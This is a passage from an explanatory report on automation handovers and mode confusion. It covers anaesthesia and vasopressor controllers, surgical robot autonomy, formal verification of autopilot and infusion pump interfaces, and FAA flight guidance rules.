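A device can also reduce its reliance on a sensor as the signal gets worse. Wahlquist and Soltesz (2025), in *Seamless integration of target-controlled infusion and closed-loop anesthesia*, simulated this for propofol. One method doses propofol using a mathematical model of how the body handles the drug, and another uses measurements of brain activity. Wahlquist and Soltesz first compared the two methods using a perfect model of the patient and a five-minute disturbance of 20 points on the BIS scale.

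| What changed | Average squared error, model only | Average squared error, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's actual depth of anaesthesia | 39.7 | 28.2 |
| Only the reading | 0 | 75.9 |

The measurements helped when the patient really changed, but did harm when the reading was false. Wahlquist and Soltesz therefore combined the two and varied the weight given to the measurement:

**assumed measurement error = minimum + (1 − signal quality ÷ 100) × (maximum − minimum)**

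In the main simulation, the assumed error had a minimum of 274 and a maximum of 19,706. When signal quality fell from 100 to 50, the assumed error rose to 9,990, about 36 times the minimum, so the controller relied much more on the model. This prevented an overdose, even though the model no longer matched the simulated patient exactly.

This fallback is promising because it avoids a sudden change of dose, but it has only worked in a simulation of one patient. It also depends on the signal quality score falling when the reading is wrong, because the controller will follow a false reading that gets a perfect score. Since there is no obvious moment of handover, staff may not realise that the device is now dosing mostly by prediction unless the display makes this clear.

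### Switching back without a jump

Returning to automatic control can be as risky as leaving it. Suppose an anaesthetist has been running a norepinephrine pump by hand at 6 millilitres per hour (mL/h) and now switches it to automatic. The target blood pressure is 70 and the measured pressure is 68, so the error is 2. A common type of controller calculates the pump rate like this:

**rate = gain × error + stored sum**

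The gain determines how strongly the controller responds to the current error. The stored sum of past errors rises while the pressure is below target and falls while the pressure is above it, so the controller gradually reaches the rate this patient needs.

With a gain of 1.5, the first part of the calculation gives 3 mL/h. To continue at the anaesthetist's rate of 6, the controller must start with the right stored sum:

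**stored sum = manual rate − gain × error = 6 − 1.5 × 2 = 3**

| Stored sum at the switch | Automatic rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 mL/h | The dose suddenly halves |
| 3 | 6 mL/h | The dose does not change |
| 9 | 12 mL/h | The dose suddenly doubles |

The stored sum might be zero because the controller has just started, or 9 mL/h because it kept adding up errors while the anaesthetist was in charge, a problem engineers call windup. Growing by 0.2 mL/h every minute, the sum would take half an hour to go from 3 to 9 mL/h.

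Engineers call a switch without a jump "bumpless transfer", and it is a standard feature of industrial controllers. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that works backwards from the manual setting to find the stored sum, as in the example. When control passes from automatic to manual, the manual setting should likewise start at the current automatic rate, not at the rate someone last entered by hand.

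Windup can also happen during automatic control, when the controller calculates a dose that the pump cannot or is not allowed to deliver. One of van Heusden and colleagues' patients cleared propofol slowly and needed very little. The controller reached its lower safety limit while the patient was still too deeply anaesthetised. If the stored sum had kept falling, the controller would have responded late when surgery began to rouse the patient. In a simulation based on this case, correcting the sum whenever the dose reached a limit let the controller respond in time. A more complex method did not respond strongly enough.

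Bumpless transfer prevents a jump in dose, but it cannot detect a wrong starting dose. If the anaesthetist entered 6 by mistake instead of 3, automatic control will start smoothly from the wrong dose. The controller also has no record of a drug that someone injected by hand a minute earlier, so the FDA suggests that devices prompt users about such treatment before resuming automatic control.

### What trials recorded about takeovers

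Several trials report how often automatic control ended early or staff interrupted it.

| Study | Treatment | Patients under automatic control | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early system described by Felippe and colleagues | Phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure | 60 | 7 patients, because of monitoring failures |
| Hureau and colleagues | Remifentanil, a painkiller | 26 | 9 patients, so that staff could give an extra dose |
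| Matsuki and colleagues | Fluids and phenylephrine | 39 | 5 patients, because blood pressure stayed low |

These numbers can't be compared as failure rates. In the first study, the equipment lost its signal, often because the patient was shivering. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025), the automation was working, but the anaesthetists switched to manual mode a total of 13 times because they thought the patient needed more painkiller than it was giving. Users of the MiniMed 670G insulin pump similarly disagreed with its dosing, and some entered false meals to get around it. The anaesthetists could overrule the software without entering false information, and could then turn it back on.

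The automatic group also received about 18 per cent less remifentanil. The software typically changed the dose 57 times per operation, compared with seven by hand. No software malfunction occurred, and an engineer was present in case one did, so the trial shows little about how an ordinary team would cope with one.

The system described in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) had a preset rule for handover. It gave phenylephrine whenever average blood pressure fell below 65, and returned control to the anaesthetist after five low readings in a row. It could not take control back during that operation, which prevented repeated switching. But the cuff took a reading only every two and a half minutes, so at least ten minutes passed between the first low reading and the fifth. An earlier warning, perhaps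 after the second dose failed to work, would have given the anaesthetist time to look for bleeding or another cause before having to take over.

The trial also recorded three problems with the muscle relaxant, none of which harmed a patient:

- A pump detected a blockage and stopped.
- Propofol flowed backwards in the tubing, so the relaxant did not reach the patient even though its syringe was moving.
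- Staff had attached an electrode incorrectly, the monitor gave bad readings, and the patient moved.

Only the last problem led staff to take manual control of the drug. Manual control would not have solved the second problem, because the syringe would still have moved without the drug getting through the blocked line. A useful alarm therefore has to signal that automatic control has ended and help staff find the fault.

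The benefits of automation are easier to measure. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six randomised trials with 215 patients. Automatic control kept blood pressure in the target range for about 34 percentage points more of the time than manual control. But the trials were too small to show whether it made serious complications more or less likely. The plausible effect ranged from an 85 per cent reduction in risk to more than a tripling.

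A system can hold blood pressure steady for hours and then fail badly in two minutes, so better average control does not show that handovers are safe. Felippe and colleagues found that studies often describe alarms and takeovers only in general terms. They want future studies to report how often staff take over, why, and how quickly they respond to alarms. With those figures, designers could choose a fallback based on how long staff actually take.

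### Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

Most surgical robots copy the movements of a surgeon's hands and do not operate by themselves. Researchers still use the six levels of autonomy for medical robots that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement |
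| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or limits movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and can stop it |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and carries them out | Supervises |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation | Has no required role |

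The levels are useful for deciding who is responsible for a plan, but they do not show how quickly a surgeon may have to take over, which matters more for handover. A level 2 robot stitching beside an artery could leave less time than a level 4 robot slowly shaping bone.

### The gallbladder experiment

In 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot, SRT-H, had performed part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. It had learned from recordings of people doing the same work. In a sequence of 17 tasks, it placed six clips on the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder and cut between them.

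One part of the software chose the next task and gave it as a short instruction in ordinary language, which another part turned into movements. If a grasp missed, the first part could issue a correction, such as moving an arm to the left. A person could also replace the instruction.

The robot completed the sequence on all eight gallbladders without anyone correcting its movements, though people had to change its instruments. It corrected itself about six times per operation. Eight successes are encouraging, but by a standard statistical calculation they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31 per cent. Unlike a living patient's, the organs did not bleed or move with breathing.

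Nobody had to take over, so the experiment did not test handover, but the self-corrections show how hard supervision might be. A surgeon watching those eight operations would have seen nearly 50 small errors and had to judge each time whether the robot was about to fix it. Stepping in every time would remove much of the benefit of automation, but waiting too long could let the robot cut the wrong structure.

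*SurgVIL* (2026) proposes using open-source surgical videos to train such robots on more data. This could reduce errors, but videos of surgeons operating contain few examples of a robot handing control to a person.

### Taking over in the middle of a step

A surgeon who takes over from a robot like SRT-H needs to know which clips are in place, what each instrument is holding and what the robot was about to do. The camera shows some of this, but a clip may be out of view, and the image does not show how hard an instrument is pulling. Displaying the current instruction would help because the surgeon could see, for example, that the robot was about to cut the duct. It would help less if the robot had mistaken the artery for the duct, since the instruction would still look correct.

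The controls also have to match. Suppose the surgeon's hand controller is three centimetres from the position that corresponds to the robot's instrument. If the instrument moved to match the hand at the moment of transfer, it could tear tissue. The solution is the same as for the norepinephrine pump:

**instrument position = hand position + stored offset**

When control switches to the surgeon, the system sets the offset so that the instrument stays still, and from then on the instrument follows the surgeon's movements. The grip needs separate treatment. If the robot is holding a bleeding vessel and the surgeon's fingers are open on the controller, the instrument should keep holding until the surgeon closes their fingers to match its grip.

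As with drugs, the robot's safest fallback depends on what it is doing. It can stop between tasks, when its instruments are clear of the tissue. If it is gripping a vessel, it may need to hold on, though keeping an instrument rigid while the patient breathes can also tear tissue. If the scissors are half closed, opening them is probably safer than finishing the cut. A designer would have to choose a fallback for each stage of each task, and the surgeon would need to know which one to expect.

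The surgeon also has to be ready to operate. Typing or speaking an instruction may be quick enough to correct a poor grasp, but stopping a bleeding artery requires direct control within seconds. A surgeon supervising several robots, or sitting away from the controls, might not get it in time. Researchers could test this on pig organs by stopping the robot at unpredictable points and recording how long surgeons take to regain control, what they misunderstand about the situation, and how much tissue they damage.

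## Finding mode confusion with formal models

Experiments with surgeons, pilots or nurses need a working machine or a simulator, and they cover only a small share of the situations that can arise. Researchers have therefore also looked for mode confusion in designs that nobody has built yet. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and they use the same kind of description for what the operator believes. A program called a model checker runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and looks for a point where they differ.

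### A worked example

A hypothetical infusion pump has a single start/stop button. When the pump has delivered the set volume, it automatically switches to a very slow "keep-open" rate, which stops the needle from clotting. In that mode, pressing the button starts the same dose again.

| Pump's mode | If the nurse presses the button | If the set volume is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Infusing | Cannot happen |
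| Infusing | Stopped | Keep-open |
| Keep-open | Infusing, with a new dose | Cannot happen |

The nurse has never heard of keep-open mode and thinks that the button starts a stopped pump and stops a running one. The analyst has to decide what counts as agreement. Fluid flows in both infusing and keep-open modes, so it is fair to count the nurse as right in either:

**the nurse thinks the pump is running exactly when it is infusing or in keep-open mode**

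Starting from a stopped pump, the shortest sequence that breaks this condition has three steps.

| Step | Event | Pump | Nurse's belief | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Stopped | Stopped | Yes |
| 1 | The nurse presses the button to start | Infusing | Running | Yes |
| 2 | The set volume is finished | Keep-open | Running | Yes |
| 3 | The nurse presses the button to stop | Infusing, with a new dose | Stopped | No |

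The pump's three modes and the nurse's two possible beliefs about the mode make six combinations. All six can occur, and in three of them the nurse's belief is wrong. If the second dose finishes and the nurse then presses the button to start another infusion, the belief becomes correct again, and the nurse may never learn that the patient had an extra dose.

One fix is to make the button stop the pump in keep-open mode. Only three combinations are then reachable, and the nurse is right in all of them, even though the nurse still doesn't know that keep-open mode exists. An operator's mental model can safely leave out a mode if that mode never changes what the operator's actions do.

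### Six features that invite confusion

Without describing the operator, engineers can also look for design features that tend to confuse people. In 1997, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues published a list of six such features. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, later applied the list to an airliner's descent. Each feature also appears in an accident described earlier.

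| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface: an input or display has different meanings in different modes | The A320's descent knob at Strasbourg |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The 777's low-speed "wake-up" function, which did not work in hold mode |
| Indirect mode change | The 737's change to retard mode at Amsterdam |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The A300's trim switch, which did nothing while an autopilot was engaged |
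| Unintended side effect | Pulling back the 777's thrust levers, which put the autothrottle in hold mode |
| Lack of feedback | MCAS on the 737 MAX, which no display showed as armed |

Four of these examples come from accidents after 1997, so the list still applies. It is also very broad. Any useful autopilot changes mode by itself, so engineers can use the list to find places worth examining but not to determine which are dangerous.

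Rodriguez, Leveson and colleagues based their example on the pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner. In the example, if the aircraft was still too fast as it neared an altitude with a speed limit, the system stopped the descent and levelled off. A message reported the excess speed, but the mode annunciation did not change. They also found an inconsistency between two similar messages. The pilot had to extend the speed brakes in response to "add drag" but did not have to do anything in response to "reduce drag", because the system would add thrust by itself if the speed fell further. They had invented many details of the design, so these findings illustrate the method but are not evidence of faults in the real MD-11.

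An earlier case study of an altitude capture on another airliner, the MD-88, had convinced Leveson's group that to find such errors they needed a simple description of what the user expects as well as a description of the software.

### The MD-88 altitude capture

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot went into capture mode to begin levelling off, and the "armed" label disappeared. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to select a faster climb. This took the autopilot out of capture mode, and because capture was no longer armed, the aircraft would have kept climbing indefinitely. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, saying "Oops, it didn't arm", and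 the aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, described this autopilot with just two variables: its vertical mode, which had four possible values, and whether capture was armed. The pilot's side needed only one variable, whether capture was on. Rushby assumed that a pilot who arms capture expects it to stay on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The two sides agreed if:

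**the pilot thinks capture is on exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is in capture mode**

The model checker found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a repair that Leveson and the NASA researcher Everett Palmer had proposed after examining the design by hand. He went on to try others, and the model checker found another mismatch after every repair except the last.

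| Design | Mismatch found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting a climb rate during capture cancels the levelling-off |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot goes into altitude hold | Pressing altitude hold on the way up cancels the armed capture |
| Pressing altitude hold only suspends capture | Pressing the capture button during capture turns off "armed", but the aircraft still levels off |
| The autopilot ignores the capture button during capture | None |

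The first mismatch was already known, so finding it again mainly showed that the method worked. The second is better evidence of the method's value, because Leveson and Palmer's repair also contained it and they had not reported it. They had warned, though, that their repair might conflict with other goals.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random. This produced many mismatches, but they no longer affected the pilot's actions once the model included a light showing whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. Real pilots check their mode displays far less reliably, as the eye-tracking experiments showed.

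The models had no more than 14 states, and each change took minutes to make and test. Most of the work is writing an accurate initial description of the machine. Rushby did not know whether the description matched the real MD-88 autopilot and offered it only as a demonstration.

### Flight guidance at NASA and Rockwell Collins

NASA and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins worked on a larger example, a business jet's flight guidance system simplified from several real ones. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues analyzed it with a theorem prover, which derives a system's properties by logic instead of checking its states one by one.

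Butler and colleagues tried to prove statements that they expected to be false, such as "the system never changes mode without an input from the crew". Every point where the proof failed revealed an indirect mode change. For example, when the aircraft flew too fast with the flight director off, the system turned the flight director on and selected two default modes. The team had to translate the model into the prover's language by hand. They also wanted a structure that Rockwell Collins could reuse across its products, which made the proofs harder.

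Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, continued the work with software that automated the translation. They looked for every way the system could enter roll mode, a default that pilots never select directly. Their list grew from 19 ways to 21. People who knew the design well had missed the two additions, though neither was surprising in hindsight.

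Joshi and colleagues also found a hidden mode, meaning one that affects what a control does but is not adequately displayed. Pressing the flight director switch could turn off a pilot's mode labels, but only if the other pilot's flight director was off. To check, the pilot had to look across at the other pilot's display. The researchers thought this particular case was probably harmless.

The same study proved that any two different combinations of modes would produce different displays. Such a proof covers only the variables included in it, and this one's list of modes left out the other pilot's flight director, so the result is consistent with the hidden mode.

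Joshi and colleagues also looked for button presses that have no visible effect. A pilot who gets no response may assume the command went through. Rushby's final repair to the MD-88 passed his own check for mode confusion but would have failed this one, because it made the autopilot ignore a button during capture.

The model checker was more automatic, but it produced exceptions one at a time, and the analyst had to rule out each one before searching for the next. The theorem prover listed all the exceptions together but needed a skilled user. Luettgen and Carreno (1999) compared three other tools on a flight guidance system and found that their strengths complemented each other.

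### Deciding whether a display is sufficient

Degani, whose cruise control story opened this subject, and the control theorist Michael Heymann developed a test of whether a display gives its user enough information. They run the machine alongside a model of a user who knows the manual and sees the display, and look for three kinds of bad combination:

- **Error state:** the user thinks the machine is in one mode, but it is in another.
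- **Blocking state:** the user can trigger a mode change without knowing that it is possible.
- **Augmenting state:** the user expects an action to change the mode, but it cannot.

Suppose the imaginary pump has a single "running" light that is on in both infusing and keep-open modes. With the light on, pressing the button may stop the pump or start a new dose. The display is insufficient because even a fully trained nurse couldn't tell from the light alone which would happen.

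Degani and Heymann also proposed a way to generate a sufficient display automatically. The idea is that two states can share a label if the user's task does not require telling them apart, and if every action or automatic change leads from both to states that also share a label. In the original pump, pressing the button stops the pump when it is infusing but switches it to infusing when it is in keep-open mode, so these modes need separate labels. In the repaired pump, the button stops the pump in both modes, so one "running" light is enough to predict what the button will do. A nurse who needs to know when the dose has finished still needs two labels.

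Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann found an autopilot in service whose pilots could not always predict the results of their actions. Formal modelling needs a detailed description of the machine's internal logic, which usually only the manufacturer has. It can show that a display contains the information operators need, but not that they will read it in time.

### A stricter definition

The other methods mostly require the operator's model to match the relevant behaviour of the machine exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau argued in 2004 that this asks for too much. A person who dials a number does not know whether the line will be free or busy, but neither result is a surprise. It would be a surprise if the telephone in the person's hand started ringing. They therefore required only that:

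**everything the user perceives the machine doing is something the user's model allows**

The machine must also not refuse to do anything that is certain according to the model. A violation counts as a mode confusion if it matters for safety, and otherwise only as an automation surprise. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of mode confusion, but it is precise enough for a program to check.

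Because of the word "perceives", they described the user's senses as well as the user's knowledge. They sorted mode confusions by cause: having wrong knowledge of the machine, wrongly leaving out something that matters for safety, failing to observe an event, and losing track. These causes need different remedies. For instance, better training may correct wrong knowledge, but it cannot help a person see an obstacle behind them.

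Bredereke and Lankenau tested the definition on a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user drives with a joystick. They found one problem just by writing down what the user could see. The back of the chair swings out in a turn, so the chair may brake for an obstacle behind the user, who can't tell why it stopped. They proposed a light to show when the automation is avoiding an obstacle.

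The model checker found two more problems. The user could move the joystick again before feeling the chair respond to the first movement, which mattered little at a top speed of 6 kilometres per hour. The user also believed that the wheels always straightened when the chair stopped, but the chair could steer while stationary. Someone who doesn't know this may be unable to turn tightly enough to get past an obstacle.

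This took considerable work. The wheelchair had no written requirements, so the researchers reconstructed its behaviour from the program code. The simplified descriptions of the chair and the user came to about 720 lines, and the search covered around 100,000 states. The "user" was Lankenau, who knew the wheelchair well and could write a mental model directly in the formal language. The method found a false belief even in an expert, but a new user would probably have others.

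### Infusion pump interfaces

Pump interfaces suit formal analysis because they have few buttons, and analysts can check many of the important properties without guessing what the nurse believes. In *The benefits of formalising design guidelines*, Paolo Masci and colleagues tested whether a user could predict the effect of the next key press from the display alone. This matters because nurses are often interrupted while programming a pump and may not remember which keys they had already pressed.

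Suppose a pump stores the value it showed before the user reached the upper limit. Pressing "down" at the maximum might return to the stored value on one occasion and go down by a single step on another. Masci and colleagues analysed number entry on two commercial pumps and identified exactly where they were unpredictable. They then used the same tools to check design changes, as well as strategies for nurses to use an unchanged pump safely.

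*Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS* (2014) describes how Masci and another team, which included FDA researchers, translated the software of a real medical device into a formal model. They used the model to generate test inputs, which let them confirm the faults on the actual software. Masci's group has also described a pump that ignored the decimal point in numbers above 100. A nurse who keyed in 100.1 would get 1001, about ten times the intended value. In effect, the decimal key had two modes, and the number already on the screen determined which one applied.

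In *Reducing number entry errors* (2010), Harold Thimbleby and Paul Cairns found that many devices accept badly formed numbers, such as one with two decimal points, and interpret them in arbitrary ways. They calculated that blocking such input could halve the chance of a tenfold error. The estimate depends on their assumptions about how people mistype, and they did not measure errors on hospital wards.

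The pump studies are stronger than the flight guidance work in one way, because they examined commercial devices instead of simplified or partly invented ones. Anyone can also reproduce a fault like the lost decimal point without knowing what the nurse was thinking. But these analyses do not show how often nurses encounter the faults, or whether they notice the wrong number before starting the infusion.

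### Where the operator's model comes from

The most obvious objection to these methods is that the analyst invents the model of the operator. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and it changes as the pilot learns and forgets. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) call the human considerably harder to model than the machine or its environment.

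Rushby answers that the aim is to find bad designs, not to describe any particular person. If a design contradicts a simple and reasonable expectation, some operators will probably hold that expectation. This is a good defence when the search finds a mismatch, but a much weaker one when it finds none, because real operators may have other beliefs that nobody tested.

Manuals and training courses are a less arbitrary source for a model. Campos, Sousa and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, built their model of an interface from the system's operations manual. Comparing a manual with the machine can expose errors in the manual. But a model based on a manual describes someone who has learned and remembered all of it, and surveys of airline pilots have found large gaps in what they know. Rushby suggested removing from the model the parts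 that people rarely use and are likely to forget, then running the search again.

Rushby also suggested checking the mental model of a pilot trained on one aircraft against a different aircraft. The captain flying Asiana 214 expected the 777's autothrottle to add thrust at low speed, as the A320's does. This check could have shown the airline that hold mode was an exception and that pilots converting from the A320 needed to know about it.

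Researchers can also interview or observe operators, or use machine learning to build models from records of their behaviour. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, warns that learned models need large, reliable datasets. Data from cameras and location tracking may also be too coarse to capture an action such as handing a part to a robot.

### Size, attention and learned components

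The number of combinations a model checker may have to search grows very quickly:

**possible states = 2 ^ (number of yes-or-no variables)**

Twenty such variables give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. Tools avoid visiting many of these states individually, but analysts usually have to simplify the model too. For the wheelchair, Bredereke and Lankenau reduced the range of speeds to standstill, slow and fast. In a 2010 study of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass found their first models too large to check and had to simplify them repeatedly, losing some of the realism they wanted.

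Simplifying a model can remove the fault it is meant to find. Rushby left out the numbers that pilots dial in, which was reasonable for a problem about altitude capture. A similar model of the A320 could show that the descent knob has two meanings, but not that dialing in "33" gives a dangerous descent in one of them.

Most of these models also leave out attention and workload. They can show that a sequence of events leads to confusion, but not how often it will happen. Askarpour notes that existing detailed simulations of human thinking take a lot of work to convert into a checkable form and can make the search too large. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the two approaches, using model checking to search widely and simulation to add detail about how the pilot and aircraft behave over time.

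A broader alternative is for analysts to work through a system's possible hazards by hand. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts one such method, developed by Leveson, to mode confusion. The method can cover organisations and safety culture, which are hard to express as states and transitions, but analysts can overlook a sequence that an exhaustive search would find.

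Learned components are also hard to model because nobody has written down their rules. The software that chose the next task for the gallbladder robot, for example, has no table of transitions. One solution is to let the modelled component choose any task at any moment and check whether the surgeon's display would still be sufficient. Rushby made a similar simplification for the MD-88, allowing sequences of events that could not physically happen. If a design passes under such loose assumptions, it will also pass under realistic ones. If it fails, the analyst has to work out whether the real component could ever behave that way, which may be very hard for a learned component.

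## From investigation to approval rules

Formal models can reveal a mode problem before anyone builds the machine, but regulators have usually learned about such problems from accidents. Aviation and medicine investigate accidents differently, which affects how many cases of mode confusion are on record and how often investigators look no further than the operator's mistake.

### Recorders and investigation boards

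An airliner carries a voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores control positions, speeds and the state of many systems. The flight data recorder in the Strasbourg crash had not stored the autopilot's modes, but US rules now require large airliners to record autopilot and autothrottle modes. After the Asiana crash, investigators could tell to the second when the autothrottle entered hold mode.

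Recorders capture what pilots did and said, but not where they looked or what they believed. Investigators try to fill this gap with interviews, simulator tests and training records.

Under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that built and operated the aircraft can take part. The published report may include their disagreements, as the Nagoya report did. In the United States, the NTSB is independent of the FAA and cannot change rules, but the government has to respond to its recommendations, normally within 90 days.

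Airlines also analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, and US pilots can send confidential reports to a NASA system that gives them some protection from penalties. These sources can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but pilots have to think an event is worth reporting. Before the Amsterdam crash, two crews had similar trouble with the same aircraft and did not report it.

### Reports about medical devices

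Many medical devices log settings and alarms, but few accidents involving them get an independent investigation. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for hospitals. England has had a national body for healthcare safety investigations since 2017, but it investigates only a few subjects. Usually the hospital examines what its own staff did and the manufacturer examines its own device.

US law requires some of these events to reach the FDA.

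| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Required, usually within 30 days | Required, usually within 30 days | Required if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Hospital | Required, to the FDA and the manufacturer | Required, to the manufacturer | Voluntary |
| Individual clinician or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

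The reporting rules count user error as one way a device can contribute to harm, so a manufacturer cannot ignore a death just because the device worked as designed. But somebody has to suspect the device first, and a patient whose glucose falls overnight may think they misjudged dinner and never find out that the pump had left its automatic mode.

The log could settle such questions if it recorded the relevant events and somebody read it, but a hospital may put a pump back into use before anyone copies its data. For closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends logging every mode switch, including switches to a fallback mode, as well as clinicians' interventions and user inputs. Such a log would give investigators much of what a flight data recorder provides, but it would not capture conversation at the bedside.

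### What the case counts leave out

A case of mode confusion has to pass several filters before it appears in anyone's statistics:

**cases on record = cases that happen × share noticed × share reported × share with enough evidence to identify**

Suppose nurses misread the mode of a certain pump 1,000 times a year. If they notice half of these errors, report a tenth of those they notice, and include enough detail in a fifth of the reports, only ten cases are recorded. A campaign that doubled reporting would double the count to 20 without making the pump more dangerous.

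Aviation has a small number of very well-documented cases, because an airliner crash is almost impossible to miss and investigators may spend a year or more on it. Medicine has many more reports, with much less detail in each. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of harm or malfunction involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 pump recalls. Those figures can't be used to calculate a rate of mode confusion or to judge which sector has the bigger problem, because most reports don't record which mode the user thought was active and the FDA doesn't know how many infusions took place.

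They are also a poor guide to how much of the problem is user error and how much is design. If a manufacturer tests a returned pump and finds that it works as intended, "user error" is the natural conclusion. But mode confusion mostly happens with machines that work as intended. Recalls have the opposite bias, since they start from a defect in the product.

Aviation has this problem too. The official investigations into the Helsinki and Moscow incidents, for example, blamed the crews and recommended no change to the autopilot. Independence helps investigators look beyond crew error, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

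A percentage split between human error and design can be misleading even with perfect data, because both can contribute to the same accident. At Strasbourg the captain probably made a mistake, and the shared knob made it easy to make and hard to see. An investigator who has to choose one category will leave out either the mistake or the design.

### The FAA's 1996 review

Nagoya led the FAA to look beyond individual accidents. The agency set up a team with members from NASA and the European aviation authorities and advisers from three universities. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (FAA, 1996), covered airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It noted that investigators cited crew error as a major factor in two thirds to three quarters of all accidents, and the team wanted to know why crews made those errors.

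The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it studied, regardless of manufacturer. It concluded that designers, regulators and training departments lacked good methods for assessing how people would perform with a system. US design rules mostly covered crew workload, so an autopilot that kept workload low could meet such a rule even if pilots misunderstood what it was doing.

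Some of the team's recommendations seem to have anticipated later accidents. The team asked the FAA to require manuals to explain when an autopilot or autothrottle would not engage, would disengage or would change to another mode. Seventeen years later, the pilots of Asiana 214 did not know that hold mode switched off the autothrottle's low-speed protection. The FAA team also warned that crews' decisions about when to use automation might not match manufacturers' assumptions. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS on the 737 MAX later failed because of a related error, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure.

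The team used existing reports and research and talked to manufacturers, airlines and pilots, so it could not say how often mode confusion occurred. But it found the same complaints across many aircraft and airlines, which makes it unlikely that the problem came from one bad design. The team also acknowledged that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, and urged regulators to make changes carefully.

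Its first recommendation was that the FAA look beyond accident counts by collecting data on "precursors", such as incidents and errors that crews had caught in time, and tracking whether changes in design and training affected them. Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether such changes work.

### The flight guidance rule

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1329* (1978) already required an autopilot that could follow navigation equipment to show its current mode, and the position of a selector switch did not count as an indication. The rule did not mention armed modes or automatic mode changes.

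In 1997 the FAA asked an advisory committee to review the US rule alongside its European counterpart, in a task called *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System Requirements Harmonization and Technology Update*. The work led to a proposed rule. According to Flight International, the FAA knew of no business jet crashes related to flight guidance systems but cited four incidents that "could just as easily have been accidents". It expected increasing complexity to make the problem worse.

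The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) finalized the new version of the rule, 12 years after the Nagoya crash. The rule applies to new designs and to significant changes to existing ones, so it didn't cover most of the airliners already flying.

The current text is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Besides the display of active and armed modes, it includes several requirements that correspond closely to accidents.

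| What the rule requires | An accident or incident that shows why |
|---|---|
| Each control for setting a target must plainly show what it does, if this is needed to prevent confusion | Strasbourg, where one knob set either a rate or an angle |
| The system must not guide the aircraft to an unsafe speed | Amsterdam, where the autopilot kept raising the nose as the speed fell |
| A pilot who pushes against the autopilot must not create a hazard by doing so | Nagoya, where the autopilot trimmed against the push |
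| A pilot who pushes against the autothrottle must not create a hazard either | Amsterdam again, where the autothrottle pulled the levers back |
| Each pilot must get a visual and audible warning when the autopilot disengages | Moscow, where the crew did not realise that it had |

The Amsterdam crash happened in 2009, but the FAA had approved that generation of 737 in the 1990s.

The rule also limits how abrupt a handover of control may be. It defines a "transient" as a disturbance in the flight path or the controls that neither the crew's inputs nor outside conditions explain. It allows transients of two sizes.

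| | Minor transient | Significant transient |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule allows it | Engaging the system, switching a mode or sensor, and normal disengagement | Disengagement in rare conditions or after a failure |
| Safety margins | Not significantly smaller | May be significantly smaller |
| Demands on the crew | Well within their abilities | More work, but no exceptional skill, alertness or strength |
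| People on board | Some discomfort | Distress, possibly with non-fatal injuries |

These limits cover only how the machine behaves during a handover. An autopilot that disconnects smoothly meets them even if the pilots have no idea why it disconnected. On Air France 447, the danger came less from the disconnection than from the pilots' response to a situation they did not understand, and no limit on transients could have prevented that response.

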